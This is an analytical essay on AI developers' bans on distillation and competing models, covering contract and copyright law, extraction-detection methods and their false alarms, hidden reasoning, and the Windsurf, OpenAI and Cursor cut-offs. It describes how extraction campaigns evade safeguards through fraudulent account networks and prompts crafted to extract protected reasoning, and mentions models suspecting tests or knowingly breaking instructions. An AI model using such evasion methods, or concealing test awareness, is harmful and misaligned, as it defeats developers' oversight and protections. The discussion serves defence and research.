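*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, an article Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson posted in December 2024, found that people constantly broke such terms and that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order. Lemley and Henderson doubt that most of the terms are enforceable, and think the bans on competition are legally weaker than the bans on harmful use.

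One problem with these terms is that a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a customer publishes a dataset of 200,000 model answers, and a company in another country that never accepted the developer's terms downloads it and trains a chatbot on it. The developer could pursue the customer, but under Anthropic's wording it would have to show that the customer was supporting someone's attempt to compete. That is hard to show if the customer just put the data online for anyone to use.

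Copyright would solve this problem for the developer, because it applies to people who never signed anything. But the developer probably has no copyright in the outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author, and a model's answer to a short prompt usually has none. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI also assign any rights they have in the outputs to the customer. The contrast with human writing is clear from *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a federal judge in Delaware ruled in February 2025 that Ross had no fair-use defence for training a competing legal search tool on summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database. Lawyers employed by Thomson Reuters had written those summaries, so there was a copyright to enforce. (Ross appealed.)

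The developer is then left with a contract claim, which federal copyright law may displace. In the United States, contract claims arise under state law, and the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court considered its contract claim equivalent to a copyright claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed the social network's claim against a company that scraped X users' public posts, because X was trying to control copying of material it did not own. Anthropic made a similar argument when Reddit sued it in 2025 for scraping users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement.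 It moved the case to federal court on the ground that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims.

Developers also have good precedents on their side. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory on disc, even though copyright did not protect the listings. The court reasoned that a contract affects only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright applies to everyone.

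*Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005) is closer to distillation. Altera made programmable chips and supplied software for designing circuits on them. Its licence let customers use the software only for Altera's chips. Clear Logic, a competitor, made substitute chips from files that customers had produced with the software. The federal appeals court that covers California held that copyright law did not displace Altera's claim, because the licence restricted how customers used the software's output, not just whether they copied it. The court also upheld Clear Logic's liability for inducing the customers to break their licences, although Clear Logic had never agreed to them.

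A competing-model clause restricts use, as the license in *Altera* did, so I expect developers to cite that case often. But training on outputs requires copying them, so a court could follow *ML Genius* instead. The developer's case is strongest against a direct customer that collected outputs on purpose, or a rival that paid such a customer to collect them, and weakest against a stranger who found the data online.

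Even a developer that wins a claim for breach of contract may not recover much. Anthropic's terms rule out damages for lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a customer spent $300,000 on Claude in that period and used the outputs to build a rival worth $50 million (invented figures), it would owe at most $300,000 for the breach. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, by contrast, OpenAI can claim lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions, and the cap on damages does not apply to wilful misconduct.

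Anthropic might be able to recover more than the damages cap in its own terms allows if a customer used false accounts. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for deliberately injuring someone, although it can limit them for an ordinary breach. A company that lied about its identity to get access may have committed fraud as well as a breach. Anthropic can also ask a court to order a customer to stop violating the terms.

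Such disputes may produce few public rulings, because Anthropic and OpenAI send most claims for damages to private arbitration. Even without a ruling, a developer can close an account based on its own reading of the clause, and a cautious university lawyer may advise against a project that no court would have stopped.

### The older ban on publishing benchmarks

Software companies have used contracts to prevent unwelcome comparisons since the 1980s. In 1983, David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin and colleagues published speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's performed badly. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, reportedly wanted the university to fire DeWitt. Oracle then barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies adopted similar terms, known as DeWitt clauses.

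DeWitt clauses lasted for decades with little testing in court. In the best-known case, New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, for telling buyers not to publish reviews or benchmarks without its consent. In 2003, a state court ordered the company to stop using the wording because it could mislead customers about their legal rights, but the ruling did not void DeWitt clauses in general. In 2016, Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. It is less clear whether the act helps a company testing a rival's product.

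Competition between suppliers has weakened the clauses too. Databricks, a data company, dropped its ban in 2021 and invited rivals to test its products as long as they allowed the same in return. Google Cloud (2025) similarly lets customers publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat the tests and let Google test the customers' own products and publish the results. But anyone acting for another very large cloud company needs Google's written consent even to run a test.

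This is fairer than a complete ban, but it still fits AI evaluation badly. Evaluators often keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and a secret test is hard for others to repeat. The customer must also run the tests itself, so a hospital using Google's services couldn't simply hand the work to an outside laboratory.

Some AI companies still use the old form. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover its AI coding products, forbid customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information. They also forbid building competing products and training AI models on the outputs without written approval. The training ban protects Cognition from copying. A published score contains almost nothing that a rival could train on, so the benchmark ban does nothing to prevent copying, but it can hide poor performance from future customers.

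### Banning by identity, purpose or output

An exclusion can depend on who the customer is, what they intend, or what they do with the outputs. Applied strictly, these rules treat the three earlier cases differently.

| Case | Ban on rivals as customers | Ban on building competing models | Ban on training with outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| University publishes a small model trained on outputs | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
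| Start-up trains a search ranker on outputs | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Rival measures its model against the service | Forbidden | Allowed if it only measures | Allowed |

A ban by identity is the simplest to apply when companies use their real names, because the developer doesn't have to prove what they intended or inspect their training data. It does little against companies that use false names. Meta uses a limited version, in which companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence for Llama. A ban by identity also stops rivals from checking the developer's published claims, and it can exclude customers only because of who owns them. If the developer is dominant in its market, competition law may limit its freedom to refuse customers.

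A ban based on purpose most closely targets the harm that developers complain about, and it does not restrict ordinary customers. It can also cover a rival that uses the model to write its training code. But purpose is hard to see from outside, and either side can easily misdescribe it. When the terms leave their central word undefined, as Anthropic's do, the developer decides what it means each time it reviews an account.

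A ban on training with outputs is clearer, because people usually know whether they have trained a model on a set of outputs. It also covers a customer who collected outputs innocently and later decided to train on them. But SpaceXSI's version forbids many uses that don't harm SpaceXSI, such as training a spam filter for the customer's own use. A breach can also be hard to prove without seeing the training data.

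I think a developer whose main concern is copying should start by banning the use of outputs to train general-purpose models, and should define "general-purpose" in the contract. The contract should also expressly let anyone, including a rival, run comparisons and publish the results. University projects like the one above would still need permission, so the developer should name someone who can give it and set a deadline for their answer. These terms would not protect researchers whose tests set off the developer's alarms, which is why some of them want a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. The terms also would not stop a rival from using the model to write its training software. To prevent that, the developer would need a separate rule about what the model may be used for, or would have to limit what the model itself will do for people who build AI.

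## Detecting distillation, and how often researchers are caught by mistake

A ban on building competing models is useful only if the developer can find out who is breaking it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check new customers, look for links between accounts, screen requests, hide the model's reasoning, ban accounts and warn other companies. Each of these measures can also stop an honest researcher.

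### Checking customers and linking accounts

A developer can ask new customers to prove their identity before they send any requests. Such checks, including the stricter ones that Anthropic now applies to students and security researchers, do little against resellers. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account in such a network, a new one replaced it.

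Developers therefore also look for signs that accounts are connected. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, the accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how much timing alone can reveal. Suppose a copier runs eight programs that share forty accounts, and each program waits for an answer before it sends its next request from another account. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the number of busy accounts stays close to eight. Forty unrelated customers would not produce such a steady total. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

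R = Var(X₁ + … + X_M) / (Var(X₁) + … + Var(X_M))

Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress, M is the number of accounts, and Var is the variance, which measures how much a quantity fluctuates. An account that is busy half the time has a variance of 0.25. If two such accounts are unrelated, their total has a variance of 0.5 and R is 1. If one is busy exactly when the other is idle, their total never changes and R is 0.

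Timing worked well for finding more of a campaign's accounts once some were known. Khilar started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and ranked all the others by how closely their timing matched. For several common ways of sharing accounts, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one in 92% to 100% of comparisons. But Khilar also included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the company looked exactly like a campaign. A university group that ran one test script through ten students' accounts probably would too.

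### Screening requests

Anthropic screens requests to its main models with a two-stage classifier (a program that sorts requests into permitted and suspicious), according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). The classifier blocks attempts to retrieve protected reasoning. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes how two stages work in its filters against dangerous content. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and a more accurate one that uses more compute rechecks whatever the first one flags. The first classifier can therefore flag more harmless requests without inconveniencing many users.

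A campaign can consist of requests that each look harmless, so some researchers compare whole batches instead. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turned each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared batches of 1,500 requests with ordinary traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

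MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here k is the similarity of two requests, the x's are requests from ordinary traffic, and the y's are requests from the new batch. The result is near zero if the new requests resemble ordinary ones as much as they resemble each other, and it grows as the two sets become less alike. The method wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of copying. It caught 59% of batches in which only 5% of the requests were copying.

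The method did worse on weekly traffic from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, set it to raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, but it raised one in 11.6%. Khilar's own detectors stayed closer to their target, but none had a good chance of catching a campaign while raising few false alarms when copiers made up 2.5% or less of the accounts. Copiers would usually make up a much smaller share of a large developer's accounts.

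### Hiding reasoning, banning accounts and sharing warnings

Developers also try to make the outputs that copiers collect less useful. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. 许超 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second 71.8%. Anthropic has since restricted how customers can reuse reasoning. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier context of a conversation with certain models, and only the organisation that made a request can use the stored reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

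Customers who keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits and may lose their accounts. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, often within two hours of a campaign starting. 许超 also reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of this traffic. The lost revenue gives Anthropic a reason not to ban paying customers carelessly, but that does little to protect a researcher who spends $200 a month.

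Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, which makes it harder for someone copying models to move from one company to the next. However, if one developer wrongly lists a university's network address, others might block the university too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, wants to raise awareness of distillation without discouraging legitimate uses, according to its *Issue Brief* (2026). But Anthropic's February announcement describes no way for a researcher to find out about a wrong listing or correct it.

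### What the developers achieved

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic was measuring "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report. The figure leaves out final answers, which distillers can still collect and which are also useful for training.

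The reduction is also Anthropic's own estimate, and it covers only the distillers Anthropic has identified. Radar Digital adds that, by Anthropic's own account, no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tested the full set of defences, and Anthropic does not know how long the results will last.

OpenAI has described one real campaign and one set of internal tests. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, traces the campaign back to the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations.

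In November, OpenAI published the share of extraction attempts that succeeded in its internal tests. The average was 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in September, and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞. The drop is evidence of progress against known attacks, but real attackers may find methods that OpenAI did not test.

The two companies' results are not comparable, because Anthropic estimated how much real copiers obtained and OpenAI counted successes in tests. Neither result measures how many honest users the defences stopped.

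### Why evaluation looks like distillation

Careful evaluators have good reasons to do most of the things that look suspicious. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English. It takes 1,000 questions, writes each in three styles, and asks every version five times because the model's answers vary. A script sends the 15,000 requests overnight, all on one subject and nearly all from the same template. The team also asks the model to explain its reasoning, to see whether the writing style affected the advice. The test has the volume, repetition and requests for reasoning that Anthropic associates with distillation.

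In the October paper, Khilar measured how often this kind of confusion happens. Harmless groups that ran a standard mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts set off one of the detectors in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. The detector responds when a group of accounts moves to a new topic together, whatever the reason. These were simulated groups in consumer chat traffic, so the rate for a developer's API could be quite different. Khilar recommends that a person review the alarms before the developer acts on them.

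Better software cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose that honest groups whose requests are just like a copier's appear in a share π of weeks, and that the developer accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks without copying. If the detector catches a share p of such campaigns, it must also flag the honest groups with probability p when they appear. That produces false alarms in at least π · p of the weeks, and therefore:

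p ≤ α / π

If such evaluators are active in half of all weeks and the developer accepts false alarms in 1% of all weeks, it can catch at most 2% of the distillation campaigns that resemble the evaluators' work. To catch more, the developer has to flag more evaluators or use evidence other than the requests, such as who the customer is.

### What "below 0.1%" counts

Anthropic reports that its classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but other writers disagree about which classifiers this figure describes. Khilar applies it to the ones that ban accounts, while Radar Digital and 许超 apply it to the ones that block requests. The second reading is more likely, since Anthropic also uses the 0.1% limit to decide which blocked requests it will charge for. If so, the classifiers block fewer than one in every 1,000 permitted requests, and the figure doesn't measure how many honest customers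 lose their accounts.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block before Claude answers, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. 许超 describes this as a way to make repeated attacks more expensive. Researchers can also be charged for requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake.

Small error rates per request add up for heavy users. If the rate were 0.1% and errors were random, someone who sent 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block, and the team with 15,000 medical questions would expect 15 wrongful blocks. Dai and Dong (2026) warn in *Let Them Steal* that counting false alarms per request can understate the risk for heavy users, and they tested their own detector on whole sessions of 50 requests. Errors are also unlikely to be random. Most customers might never see one, while a team whose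 questions resemble extraction might see hundreds. If the blocks fall mainly on one type of question, they can also distort the team's results.

The published false-alarm rates use several different units:

| Source of the rate | Wrongly flagged | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | Under 0.1% | Permitted requests, on the likelier reading |
| Liu and colleagues' detector | 0.3% | Harmless batches of 1,500 requests |
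| Khilar's topic detectors, on later data | 1.8% to 1.9% | Groups of accounts over a week without copying |
| Khilar's timing detectors | Up to 4% | Random groups of accounts |

A researcher would most like to know what share of researchers a developer wrongly flags, and none of these rates provides that.

### How a low average can hide a heavy burden

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 1,000,000 accounts, and 500 of them distil its model. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,500. That gives 475 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about a third of the flagged accounts are copiers. In general:

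share of flags that are correct = d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

Here b is the share of accounts that distil (0.0005), d is the share of those that the detector catches (0.95), and f is the false-positive rate (0.001). With these values, only 32% of flagged accounts are actually distilling. The detector is accurate, but honest accounts outnumber distilling ones by about 2,000 to 1, so even a 0.1% false-positive rate produces more wrong flags than right ones.

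Now suppose that 2,000 of the honest accounts belong to evaluators, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, or 100, because their traffic resembles copying. If it also wrongly flags 900 other honest customers, the overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but an evaluator is about 55 times as likely to be flagged as any other honest customer.

The developer then adds a human review before it bans anyone. The reviewers confirm 95% of the copiers. They clear 90% of the ordinary customers but only 70% of the evaluators, whose traffic is harder to tell from copying.

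| Group | Accounts | Flagged by the detector | Banned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 500 | 475 | 451 |
| Evaluators | 2,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Other honest customers | 997,500 | 900 | 90 |

About 79% of the banned accounts belong to copiers, compared with 32% of the flagged accounts. Of the 100 evaluators flagged, only 30 are banned, but evaluators make up a quarter of the mistaken bans, compared with a tenth of the mistaken flags. To do better, reviewers probably need to ask account holders what their traffic is for, instead of only rechecking the same logs.

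Reviewing these 1,475 cases would also take about 490 hours at 20 minutes per account, and a copier can collect a lot of data before the developer decides. The developer could slow a suspicious account down at once and ban it only after the review. It could also ask known evaluators to run their usual tests, measure what share of these evaluators it flags, and publish that rate separately from the average.

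### What hidden reasoning costs researchers

Hiding a model's reasoning affects every outside researcher, including those the detectors never flag. Researchers read reasoning traces to learn why a model did something, for example whether it suspected a test or knew that a shortcut broke its instructions. O'Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that reasoning traces, though not always reliable, often give the first sign that an autonomous system is going wrong. Without them, a faulty process can run longer before anyone notices.

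Summaries can leave out what a researcher wants to count. To use invented numbers, suppose a model remarks in 80 of 1,000 traces that it is probably being tested, and the summaries keep that remark in 20 of those cases. A researcher who sees only the summaries would report 2% instead of 8% and have no way to discover the error.

The restrictions on editing may also rule out some experiments. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its stated reasoning by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's API now drops the later reasoning when a user edits an earlier message. Researchers can still run such experiments on downloadable models, but the results may not hold for the commercial models that most people use.

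A developer could instead publish reasoning that it has altered to make it less useful for training. One such method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the model picks its words. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested it on 2,470 mathematics problems and found that 59.5% of the reasoning traces were degenerate, mostly through endless repetition, compared with 1.0% without the defence. Such traces are also of little use to safety researchers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a newer attempt to keep published reasoning useful to readers while making it worse for training.

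Developers respond that full traces would help copiers build dangerous models, and OpenAI cites its cybersecurity experiment as evidence. Developers also show raw reasoning to some evaluators they choose, such as METR. The safety argument deserves weight, but hiding traces gives only partial protection if reinforcement learning can make up for their absence, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found. A researcher who wants to check a developer's explanation of why its model misbehaved must get that developer's approval or rely on its summaries.

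## Cutting off a company: Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor

Companies that distil a model in secret use false names, so a developer has to find them before it can act. But when a customer buys access under its own name, the developer only has to decide whether to keep selling. Anthropic stopped most of its direct supply to Windsurf in June 2025 and closed OpenAI's API access the following month. OpenAI gave Cursor notice in August 2026, then changed its mind in December.

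### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf's coding assistant lets programmers choose among several companies' models. Windsurf bought capacity directly from Anthropic, so its users could pick Claude without an Anthropic account. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), news emerged in April 2025 that OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. Later reports put the price at $3 billion.

In early June, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was cutting off nearly all of this capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, Windsurf complained that it had been given less than a week's notice. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said the notice was less than five days, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*.

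Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity from other companies that host it, but too little to meet demand at such short notice. It removed direct access to Claude for people on its free plan and on trials, and let them connect their own Anthropic accounts instead. This arrangement is called "bring your own key", after the code that identifies and bills an API customer. Windsurf also offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount. Users already needed their own key for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic had not given Windsurf direct access when it launched the Claude 4 models, The American Bazaar reported.

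Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a conference that week that the main reason for the decision was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships. Windsurf answered that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry.

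Techzine noted in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still an independent company. OpenAI never bought it, and the deal had collapsed by 11 July, Garfinkle (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. Google instead agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire Mohan and a few colleagues, without taking a stake, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025).

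Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf. Cognition told its staff that Windsurf's editor now had full access to the latest Claude models. In a video quoted in VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*, Windsurf's new chief executive, Jeff Wang, said, "And of course, we're friends with Anthropic again." By 16 July, about six weeks after the cut-off, all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

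The quick return of access suggests that Anthropic objected to OpenAI as an owner much more than to Windsurf's product. Windsurf competed with Claude Code before and after the sale, and so does Devin. The role of the capacity shortage is harder to judge from outside, because Anthropic was adding computing power from Amazon at the time and the shortage may have eased by July.

Kaplan's remark also fits poorly with the fact that OpenAI had its own access to the Claude API in June and kept it for almost two more months. Supplying a popular product that OpenAI owned would have been a much bigger commitment than supplying OpenAI's engineers, but Anthropic was already providing Claude to OpenAI when it cut off Windsurf, which OpenAI had not bought.

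### OpenAI, July 2025

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access on 29 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. Some accounts date this to August because WIRED first reported it on 1 August.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a WIRED report in which Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The terms in question were the competing-model clause and the ban on reverse engineering.

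WIRED's sources described a different activity, in which OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and compared it with OpenAI's own models on tasks such as coding and creative writing. OpenAI also checked how Claude responded to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. The results helped OpenAI see how its own models behaved under similar conditions and adjust them.

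Both descriptions could be true, but having Claude write software for GPT-5 would be a much clearer breach of the clause than comparing the two models. Nulty did not say what the staff used the coding tools for, and did not allege that OpenAI had trained a model on Claude's answers.

OpenAI defended only the comparisons. Hannah Wong, its chief communications officer, said it was "industry standard" to evaluate other AI systems, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) summarises OpenAI's position as being that it used the API for benchmarking and not to work on its own code. Neither company released usage records, which would show who was right.

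Nulty also promised that Anthropic would "continue to ensure OpenAI has API access" for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify, although the statement quoted by WIRED names OpenAI. Neither company seems to have said since whether the access continued, or with what limits. They published safety tests of each other's models later that August, but those tests were a specially arranged joint project, so they are poor evidence about OpenAI's everyday access.

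If OpenAI kept its access for evaluation, Anthropic stopped only one kind of use, and OpenAI could still run its safety comparisons. If OpenAI lost that access too, Anthropic excluded a rival with the skill and motive to check its claims. Even then, the public may have lost little, because OpenAI apparently ran the comparisons for its own purposes.

### Cursor, August to December 2026

Cursor is another coding tool that offers models from several companies, and OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX and Cursor had already released a model together, Grok 4.5, in July, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

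OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end its contract with Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shutoff on 12 November, 76 days later, and said this was the longest notice the contract allowed. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. Cursor's users would keep the existing models until the shutoff, but Cursor would not get Astra, OpenAI's next model.

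OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, given its experience with Musk's companies. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, which OpenAI described as similar to xAI's own. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything and said it had enormous respect for Cursor's team.

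Musk's reported answer in court was a little narrower than that. Asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he said "Partly". Such distillation would breach OpenAI's terms, but we can't tell from his answer how much xAI took, from which models, or how much Grok improved as a result.

This is still better evidence than Anthropic offered in either of its cases, because it came from the head of the accused company. But it concerns xAI, and OpenAI had to infer from it what SpaceX would do with Cursor. The inference is plausible, because once one company owned both xAI and Cursor, the people who trained Grok might be able to reach the OpenAI outputs that passed through Cursor. OpenAI had other reasons to distrust Musk, who had sued it and lost in May, so an outsider can't easily separate its concern about copying from its broader dispute with him.

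Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Musk wrote "I couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Both replies appear in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), which quotes Reuters.

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which had a partnership with SpaceX, said it planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, a coding tool owned by a rival developer. A year earlier, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf because a rival might buy the company. Anthropic evidently has no general rule against supplying companies that rivals own, and its decisions depend a good deal on who the rival is.

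On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product and will give more developers and businesses access to Astra models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family.

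OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what the protections were.

### The grounds compared

| | Windsurf | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
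| Main ground | Ownership: a rival's reported purchase | Past conduct: use of Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 | Expected conduct, after a change of ownership |
| Public evidence | Press reports of a deal that later collapsed | Anthropic's statement; OpenAI defended its comparisons | Musk's testimony about xAI; an earlier dispute with Twitter |
| Notice | Less than a week | None reported | 76 days, later extended |
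| What the supplier cut | Nearly all direct capacity for Claude 3.x models | OpenAI's API access | The whole supply contract from 12 November; Astra at once |
| What stayed open | Users' own keys; some capacity from other hosts | Benchmarking and safety evaluation, by Anthropic's promise | Existing models until the shutoff; users' own keys |
| Outcome | Direct access back by 16 July 2025 | Unclear whether the promised access continued | Reversed on 2 December 2026 |

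None of these cases involved publicly proven misconduct by the customer that lost access. OpenAI's case comes closest because OpenAI acknowledged evaluating Claude, but it and Anthropic disagreed about whether that broke any rule.

Past conduct is the fairest reason to cut off a customer, because the customer can respond to the accusation and can avoid the penalty by following the rules. But the supplier needs evidence, which it may not get until after the copying has happened.

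A supplier can easily check who owns a customer once a sale has closed. Before then, a supplier that acts on ownership is relying on a rumour or a forecast. Ownership also doesn't show what the customer has done, so Windsurf could have complied with every term and still lost its capacity.

A supplier that cuts off a customer based on expected conduct can act before any harm occurs, and a supplier with good reason to distrust a customer's new owner shouldn't have to wait for its model to be copied. But a customer cannot prove what it will not do in future, so a supplier that relies on a prediction should say what would change its mind, such as an audit or a separate store for the outputs. OpenAI's August notice set no such conditions, although the two companies later agreed on terms.

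### How much notice to give

Advance notice mainly protects the customer's users. A software company that relies on a coding tool has to test how a replacement model handles its code, adjust its instructions and perhaps put the new supplier through a security review. It can't do that in five days, though most companies probably could in 76.

Notice also gives a dishonest customer time to collect outputs. Anthropic attributed about 1.6 million exchanges a day to Alibaba's campaign in mid-2026. At that rate, a customer could collect about 120 million exchanges in 76 days. Leaving the existing models available for so long would have made little sense if OpenAI had expected SpaceX to start copying at once.

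OpenAI reduced this risk by continuing to supply the models that Cursor's users already depended on while withholding Astra, which no Cursor user relied on yet and which would have been more valuable to a copier. Other suppliers could do the same. The customer's product would still fall behind those of competitors that have the new model, but software that people already use would keep working.

Anthropic did almost the opposite with Windsurf. It had already withheld direct access to its newest models, and then it removed the older ones that people were using. Limited computing capacity could justify that, since requests from Windsurf users take up hardware that other customers could use. Fear of copying is a weaker justification, because Anthropic reported no suspicious use by Windsurf, and OpenAI could query Claude through its own account.

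The change-of-ownership clause in OpenAI's contract with Cursor is also useful because it allows cancellation only after ownership has changed. If Anthropic had waited for a change of ownership, it would never have cut off Windsurf. A supplier worried about the months before closing could forbid the customer to share outputs with the buyer during that time, and keep the right to stop supply immediately if the customer does.

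But a time limit on the right to cancel also encourages the supplier to give notice early. If OpenAI had let the period run out while it negotiated with SpaceX, it would have lost an easy way to leave the contract. OpenAI may therefore have given notice in August partly to preserve its right to cancel, which would help explain why it extended the deadline and then dropped it. Cursor's users could not have known this in August, and some presumably spent the autumn preparing to move.

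Customers can't rely on the law to give them longer notice. Constantin pointed out in August that the European Union's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers when they choose to leave a provider, but not when the provider cuts them off.

### Cutting off the company or the use

A supplier can close a customer's account or forbid only the uses it objects to. Anthropic promised to take the second approach with OpenAI, whose engineers could still evaluate Claude but could no longer use it to help them write software.

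For such a promise to work, the supplier must be able to tell the two uses apart. The simplest way is a separate account for evaluation, with a named person responsible for it and a limit on volume. A rival that asked 5,000 test questions five times each would get 25,000 answers, about 3% of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models. A limit of that size would allow a careful comparison but make the account a poor source of training data, provided it shows no more of the model's reasoning than an ordinary account does.

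A volume limit doesn't stop the rival from using benchmark results to improve its own model. But if the supplier also forbids that use, its promise to permit benchmarking is worthless.

Windsurf and Cursor were harder to divide in this way, because their business was reselling the model. In both cases, users with their own API keys could continue. Each of these users has a contract directly with the developer instead of buying access through the coding tool, pays the developer the standard price, and can individually lose their account for misuse.

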